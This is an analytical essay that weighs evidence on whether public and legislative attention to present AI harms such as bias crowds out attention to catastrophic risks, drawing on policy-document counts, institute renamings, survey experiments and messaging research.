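Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government), ministers said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead concentrate on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek, the institute's stated goal when it opened in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms.

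Loss of control also remained in the AI Security Institute's remit. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with it. He said other programmes in his department dealt with bias, including one that supports new ways of reducing discrimination.

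When the British government narrowed the institute's work, it dropped bias, a present harm, and kept the catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what the reverse claim predicts. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute saw it as a turn towards defence and national security.

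The new remit may not have freed many staff to work on catastrophic risk. Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, work on bias had never taken much time from work on weapons. The institute also still covers some present harms, since it gained a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Work on fraud is now more likely than work on discrimination to take researchers' time away from testing whether models can help with pathogens.

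The United States followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would be the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested and would help defend American technology against foreign regulation.

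The renamed centre kept part of the old agenda. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's promise to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also look for foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems. A government can attribute these security risks to an enemy or a criminal. Lutnick's examples didn't include loss of control, which in 2025 was harder to demonstrate than a model's knowledge of chemistry.

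In both countries, then, some work on catastrophic risk survived after "safety" had become unpopular because it was tied to national security, while work on bias had no such protection. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Testing how well a model can hack doesn't show whether it will stay inside the environment its developer built for it.

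## What do counts of laws and policy documents show?

Counting a whole collection of documents makes it harder to pick only the laws and summit declarations that suit an argument about AI policy priorities. In a 2026 count of 684 American federal documents, more mention dangerous AI capabilities than mention discrimination, while state documents mention discrimination more often. Counts show how often a subject comes up but not why, so neither pattern can establish that one subject displaced the other.

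### How the mapping project scores a document

The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a project with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that uses a language model to record which risks each document in AGORA covers. AGORA is CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. By April 2026 the two groups had classified more than 1,000 documents, most of them American.

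A "document" can be a whole law or a single section of a longer one. If a defence act has a section about using AI to plan aerial refuelling, that section counts as one document.

The risks come from *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published lists of AI risks that sorted them into 24 kinds. The model scores each document from 1 to 3 for each kind. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A score of 2 means the document mentions the risk in at most a few sentences, with no specific measures against it. A score of 3, or "good coverage", means the document clearly describes such measures, usually in a paragraph or more.

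A bill whose preamble warns that AI could help terrorists make a virus gets a 2 for weapons. If it also tells developers how to test their models for this danger, it gets a 3. A bill that makes employers register their hiring software but never mentions bias gets a 1 for discrimination, because a document has to address the risk itself to score higher.

The researchers chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the whole archive after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. This was a small trial, and a fuller validation is under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to record coverage where a document has only general language about governance. In its earlier *AI Governance Map*, it told readers to disregard the count for one risk, "governance failure", because the model had misapplied the term. The scores are good enough for broad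 comparisons, but a difference of a few documents means little.

### What 684 federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines the federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The study is mainly about which industries the documents neglect, but its counts can also be used to compare coverage of different risks.

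| Risk | Brief mention | Good coverage | Total | Share of 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 50 | 37 | 87 | 12.7% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 52 | 32 | 84 | 12.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 136 | 48 | 184 | 26.9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 83 | 40 | 123 | 18.0% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 64 | 48 | 112 | 16.4% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 28 | 10 | 38 | 5.6% |

Of the 684 documents, 87 (12.7%) discuss discrimination, 50 of them briefly and 37 in detail. More documents, 123 (18.0%), discuss dangerous capabilities, but the number that do so in detail is 40, nearly the same as for discrimination.

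About seven in eight documents don't mention discrimination, which is evidence against the view that it has dominated federal AI policy. The figures do support the complaint that the government has neglected loss of control, since only 10 documents in six years, or 1.5% of the total, gave good coverage to AI that pursues its own goals.

The comparison also depends on which present harms we count. More documents mention privacy than any of the three catastrophic risks in the table. The most common subject is the security of AI systems against attack, mentioned in 332 documents. Another 251 mention competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems to get ahead.

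### Why the rows cannot be added

The categories overlap, so adding up the three catastrophic rows and comparing the total with the rows on fairness could mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that uses the same 24 risks, "cyberattacks and weapons" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what a model can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the model's own aims. A model that helps someone make a virus plausibly belongs in both.

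Between 123 and 273 of the documents, or 18.0% to 39.9%, mention at least one of the three risks. The upper limit is the sum of the three rows (123 + 112 + 38) and assumes that no document mentions more than one of these risks. The lower limit assumes that every document in the two smaller groups is also in the largest. For the two rows on fairness, the limits are 87 and 171, or 12.7% and 25.0%. Since the two ranges overlap, we can't tell from the totals which group of risks appears in more documents. Someone with the score for each document could find out by counting each document once.

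Hung and colleagues also appear to have swapped two descriptions in the appendix that lists the counts. The text about cyberweapons and biological weapons is under "fraud", and the text about scams is under "cyberattacks". If only the descriptions are misplaced, the total for weapons is 112, as in the table above. But the numbering also differs from the original taxonomy, in which 4.2 is weapons and 4.3 is fraud. If the names are wrong and the descriptions are right, the total for weapons is 160 documents, or 23.4%, and the total for fraud is 112. Either way, weapons have a higher total than discrimination.

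### The weight of defence bills

The federal emphasis on security partly reflects the kind of bill that Congress passes. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 documents enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from the acts that authorise defence spending. Congress passes one every year, and members attach sections about AI to it.

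Most of the 147 documents commission studies, support research or bring officials and companies together. One calls for a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI. This is preparation for a catastrophe, but it doesn't require the developer of a language model to test what information about viruses the model can provide. The Emerging Technology Observatory found very few documents that place concrete requirements on AI systems.

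Whether 18% is a reasonable share for dangerous capabilities depends on how serious the danger is. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate all 24 risks. The experts rated dangerous capabilities among the most severe, estimating on average a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a failure could qualify on financial losses alone.

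The experts also placed the concentration of power among the five most severe risks. Only 21 federal documents mention it, and just one gives it good coverage. By these ratings, federal documents neglect some of the worst risks, including this one, which many critics of present harms care about. Meredith Whittaker, for instance, objected to exempting the largest AI companies from European rules.

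### State bills and committee reports

State legislators gave fairness more weight. The Research Institute for Social Equity at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU RISE) counted 888 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, more than half of them in 2024. The most common topics were use by government (296 bills), use by private companies (264), and studies and task forces (169). "Responsible use" ranked fourth, with 138 bills (15.5%) that would prohibit AI tools that contribute to discrimination or other unjustified differences in treatment. Another 94 concerned AI's effects on work.

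The 15.5% is not directly comparable with the federal 12.7%, because VCU RISE sorted bills by topic, while the mapping project looked for any mention of a risk. Catastrophic risk is not among the topics VCU RISE names, so a bill like California's SB 1047 would have to go under a broader heading. VCU RISE is an institute for social equity and was looking for equity in the bills. It wrote that equity did not seem to be a primary concern "at first glance", but that it appeared quite often in bill summaries.

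Only 142 of the 888 bills passed, and 16 of those were about responsible use. State legislators proposed many rules against discrimination but adopted few.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison with the federal counts. It sorts the risks mentioned in the reports of 18 state AI committees into the same 24 kinds. Unfair discrimination came up in 11 of the 18 reports (61%), dangerous capabilities in two, and AI pursuing its own goals in none. For cyberattacks and weapons, the paper gives 16% in one place and 13% in another. The 16% figure must be right, because three reports out of 18 is 16.7% and no whole number of reports comes to 13%.

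The researchers compared the committees' reports with the research literature in the MIT repository. Discrimination appeared in 63% of the research documents, weapons in 57% and AI pursuing its own goals in 48%. The committees' reports covered discrimination about as often as the research literature did, but covered catastrophic risks far less often. These figures strongly support the view that the states neglected frontier risks.

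The reverse claim also needs a causal explanation, and the committees' instructions suggest one that has little to do with fairness. Eleven of the committees wanted to help their state's economy benefit from AI, and ten wanted to improve government services. A committee studying how a motor vehicle office could use a chatbot has little reason to discuss pathogens, even if it never discusses bias. Industry also tended to have more influence on the committees than campaigners did. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

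The committees also paid less attention than researchers to environmental harm and the concentration of power. If attention to discrimination had crowded out attention to weapons, we would expect the reports that discuss discrimination most to discuss weapons least. We can't check this from separate percentages for each risk, and only three reports mention weapons, which is too few for a useful comparison.

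### One author's scores for 21 instruments

In the forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) examined a smaller set of texts for enforcement as well as coverage, scoring 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 kinds of risk. A text scored 0 for a risk it ignored, 1 for a risk it only mentioned, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties or similar powers.

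The average of all 609 scores was 0.64. Franklin sorted the risks into eight groups, and "alignment and control" scored highest, at 1.04. "Security and conflict" scored 0.73, and "human and societal" risks scored 0.35. On this scale, the risk of losing control of AI gets more attention than most others, whereas we would expect the opposite if the reverse claim were true.

This is one author's scoring, and Franklin chose the texts partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which would tend to raise the scores for frontier risks. None of the eight groups is discrimination, so the averages don't directly compare the two concerns in this dispute. The voluntary policies of AI companies also raise the averages. On security and conflict, Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored about 2.3 each and OpenAI scored 2.0. Without those three policies, the average for the other 18 texts is:

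(21 × 0.73 − 2.3 − 2.3 − 2.0) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.49

The EU AI Act scored 0.5 on security and conflict, which is typical of the rest, and 1.3 on alignment and control. Its security score may be low because the Act excludes military AI and leaves detail on weapons and cyberattacks to the Code of Practice.

Franklin thinks governments and companies write rules for the risks they already have tools to manage, however large or small those risks are. Hung and colleagues similarly found that federal documents refer more often to risks that fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security. This tendency would explain why few documents address loss of control, even if attention to present harms crowds nothing out.

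### What a count leaves out

Hung and colleagues count a proposed bill the same as an enacted law, so a senator's bill on AI and pathogens adds as much to the total as a statute with penalties, even if the senator knows it will never get a vote. A major executive order also counts the same as a narrow provision. "Good coverage" measures only how much detail a document contains, not whether anyone enforces its rules or whether they work.

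Bills aren't independent of one another, either. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills and found that they often borrow each other's language (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). Dean Ball had already listed twelve states with bills much like Colorado's. These would count as twelve separate signs of concern about discrimination, though legislators may have spent much less time on them than on twelve original bills.

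AGORA also leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about it. The counts exclude the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in hiring whether or not the employer uses software, and the general criminal laws against hacking and biological weapons. A legislature may write little about AI and discrimination because it thinks existing law covers the problem. Far fewer older laws cover loss of control, so its low count is more worrying than a low count for discrimination would be.

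Even a perfect count of one period would not measure displacement. Suppose a legislature produces 100 AI documents in one year, 10 of them on weapons. The next year it produces 200, with 16 on weapons, and most of the growth is in documents on discrimination. The share on weapons has fallen from 10% to 8%, although the legislature is doing more about weapons. In Häggström's terms, total attention has grown, and both subjects receive more of it.

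### How to test for displacement

Testing whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another requires following the same legislature over time. The federal study can't do this because it combines six years of totals, a period in which ChatGPT was released and the presidency changed hands twice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* compares state laws by year. The AI laws that states enacted in 2024 concentrated on high-risk systems and automated decisions, while those enacted in 2025 were more varied and included laws on frontier models. Work on discrimination evidently didn't prevent the later laws, but a proponent of the reverse claim could reply that the states would have passed them sooner if they hadn't been busy with discrimination.

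To answer that, researchers need a comparison with a legislature that wasn't busy with discrimination. Suppose two similar states each considered six measures on frontier models in one session. A scandal over a biased welfare algorithm then breaks out in the first state but not in the second. In the next session, the first state considers nine such measures and the second considers twelve. The estimated effect of the scandal is the difference between the two changes:

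(9 − 6) − (12 − 6) = −3

The first state considered three fewer measures than we would expect from the second state's experience. That would be evidence of crowding out, even though the first state's total rose. If it had considered more measures than expected, that would suggest that the scandal had drawn attention to frontier models too. Totals this small vary for many reasons, so researchers would need to compare many such pairs of states.

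Researchers would also have to count enacted laws separately from proposals, and count copies of the same bill only once. Records of committee hearings would be more useful than bills, because they could show whether a committee dropped a hearing on frontier models to make room for one on hiring software.

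## Does hearing about present harms make people worry less about catastrophe?

Premise 1(a) of the reverse claim is that present harms use up the limited attention people give to AI. Unlike a count of documents, an experiment can test this by showing some people news about present harms, showing others nothing, and comparing how much the two groups then worry about catastrophe. The largest experiments on the subject included both groups, but the published article reports only how news about catastrophe affects worry about present harms.

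### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand, which made it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

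In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. A third group read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

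In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms. They came to think this question mixed up two things, so in the second they asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
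|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
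| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would come out significant by chance even if no headline had any effect. The adjusted figures account for this.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of existential harm, with a rise of 0.28 points, or 7% of the scale's range. Worry about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

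The exception is in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower. The distraction argument predicts such a fall, and after adjustment it narrowly misses significance. It didn't recur in the third experiment, where the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 before adjustment, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely in that sample. The two results may differ for reasons other than chance, because half the participants in the second experiment were British, and participants in that experiment rated one statement of each kind while those in the third rated them all.

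### The missing comparison

For the reverse claim, the important group is the one that read about present harms. The effect to calculate is:

average worry about existential risk after headlines on present harms − average worry about existential risk in the control group

A negative difference would be evidence of crowding out, and a positive one would mean that worry had spread from one danger to the other. Hoes and Gilardi don't report this difference or test its significance, though they chart all four groups' average ratings in the third experiment. Another researcher could calculate it from their publicly archived data and code.

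Until someone publishes that result, the experiments are good evidence against the original distraction argument but provide little evidence about the reverse one. The two effects could differ because most participants already thought present harms were likely, so they may have learned little from headlines about bias and more from headlines about extinction.

Participants rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, and AI as less capable of causing them, but thought the impact would be about the same. Years of news about biased software could have made existential risks seem less likely, or people may simply find extinction harder to believe. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't separate these explanations, because the control group had been exposed to the same news.

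### Do worries compete or spread?

*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes two rival ideas from psychology about this question: the "finite pool of worry", in which anxiety about one threat leaves less for others, and affect generalisation, in which anxiety about one threat makes people more anxious about the rest. The evidence so far is mixed.

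The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of the finite pool of worry. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for their own families, the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

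But people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. So people can keep worrying about a danger while public discussion moves to other topics, and a survey of their worries would not show the change.

The comparison with climate change may also make concern about AI catastrophe look harder to displace than it is. Earlier research found that the 2008 recession did displace concern about climate change, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for more people. Fear of catastrophic AI risk is newer, and may be as easy to displace as concern about climate change was in 2008.

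Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu, uses two terms from economics. Worries are substitutes if more of one leads people to worry less about the other, and complements if it leads them to worry more. Worries about police brutality and about police faking evidence are probably complements, because each makes people more likely to believe that the police misbehave. Unrelated worries, such as a deadlocked Congress and a new virus abroad, hardly affect each other, although both take up newspaper columns. The post argues that it would be strange if worries about present and future dangers from AI were among the few real substitutes.

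The argument also counts against the reverse claim. But it rests on analogies, which can mislead here. A story about a biased hiring tool may make readers suspicious of AI in general, or it may only convince them that some employers are careless.

Substitution is more plausible for money. The essay's example is a fund earmarked for disability, whose managers must choose between funding research into cures and supporting disabled people. According to Astral Codex Ten, private money for AI risk seldom works like that, because donors who lost interest in superintelligence would probably turn to pandemics or nuclear war before algorithmic bias. Foundations that fund work on bias would probably not switch to pathogens either. But a public body with one budget for all its AI work, such as the EU's AI Office, is much more like the disability fund.

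### What happened to attention in 2023

In spring 2023, the letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction gave existential risk a burst of publicity. If the public had a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, interest in present harms should have fallen.

Attention to existential risk mostly didn't draw attention away from present harms. Google searches for leading AI ethicists and their organisations stayed about level or rose. In a statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, more searches for existential risk went with fewer searches for two of 14 related topics, copyright and AI ethics. They also went with more searches for two others, the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. There was no clear link with the other ten. Copyright is a poor indicator because most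 people who search for it aren't thinking about AI.

Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender gained Twitter followers faster during or after the publicity. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant, and gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years. Biden's executive order that October covered both kinds of harm.

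These indicators are all weak. Follower counts partly measure fame, and a foundation may take months to approve a grant, so some of the money may reflect decisions made before the publicity. Like the headline experiments, these indicators also test the original argument.

Environmental policy offers a parallel for the reverse claim, with air pollution as the present harm and climate change as the larger future one. Santosh Harish, an air pollution specialist, has said that rich countries began to care about climate change after they brought air pollution under control. If he is right, dealing with air pollution first did not stop them from taking up climate change, though it may have delayed them.

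Arguably, this dispute also matters less than it seems. How much effort people want spent on preventing extinction depends on how likely they think it is, whatever happens to work on bias. If people agreed on the size of the risks, most of the dispute over distraction would disappear. Until they do, data on Google searches won't settle it. This is a good reason to argue about the risks first, but an official who takes both bias and extinction seriously still needs to know whether work on one will slow down work on the other.

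### Which messages move people to act?

Worry doesn't always lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper is meant to help campaigners mobilise the public, so its recommendations need more caution than its data.

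Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average across the survey.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality and mental health did badly, and those about existential risk came last overall. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six topics.

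Two of these results fit poorly with the usual form of the reverse claim. Inequality, the theme closest to discrimination, was also among the weakest, so the present harms that move people most are not the ones Eth complained about in Paris. Weapons did noticeably better than extinction, so a campaign about AI-designed pathogens might succeed where one about human extinction fails.

The test can't show that worry about present harms crowds out worry about catastrophe, because each person can pick only one of four messages as the most compelling. Someone who worries a great deal about both jobs and extinction but picks the message about jobs would give the same answer as someone who worries only about jobs. In other polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

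Proponents of the reverse claim can still cite the ranking. If politicians respond to what moves voters, they will write laws about jobs and children, which may do nothing about frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns on these issues could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, that calm the public without giving governments new ability to oversee AI.

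Trippenbach and colleagues conclude the opposite. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered a 16-year-old's suicide and the lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it. They argue that public anger about such cases could lead to testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophe. They illustrate this with the way separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy, but they don't present the comparison as a forecast.

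The outcome depends on what the law requires. A rule that developers must test every model for any serious danger before release could cover both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that can help make a virus, while a rule that chatbots must check users' ages covers only the chatbot.

People who fear catastrophe disagree about the risk of joining a broader campaign. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing worry among them that taking up everyday concerns would push existential risk out of legislation. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement that tries to address everyone's complaints will drop the one that ought to be central. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups will shape the result, so the legislation will leave out the concerns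 of people who don't take part. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 against the race to build more powerful AI drew a couple of hundred people at most, which suggests the narrower approach has not yet built much public pressure.

### From opinion to agendas

Most of this evidence is about what individuals think, read or find persuasive, while the reverse claim is about what governments do. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed individuals, whose answers can't show whether a legislature's agenda, a funder's grants or a regulator's priorities have changed.

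Narayanan, who signed the 2023 brief on general-purpose AI, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument, both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that influence policy. He treats these as separate questions. He thinks safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

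Public opinion may also have less influence on AI policy than either side assumes. Trippenbach and colleagues describe surveys in which people rank AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions largely decide the policy, which leaves more room for lobbyists.

Even where voters do have influence, their worries and a legislature's agenda can move in different directions. Suppose a story about a chatbot and a child makes people more worried about every danger from AI. A survey would show worry spreading, which is the opposite of crowding out. But if a committee has time for only one AI hearing that session and holds it on age limits instead of frontier models, frontier models lose their place on the agenda even though voters are no less worried about them.
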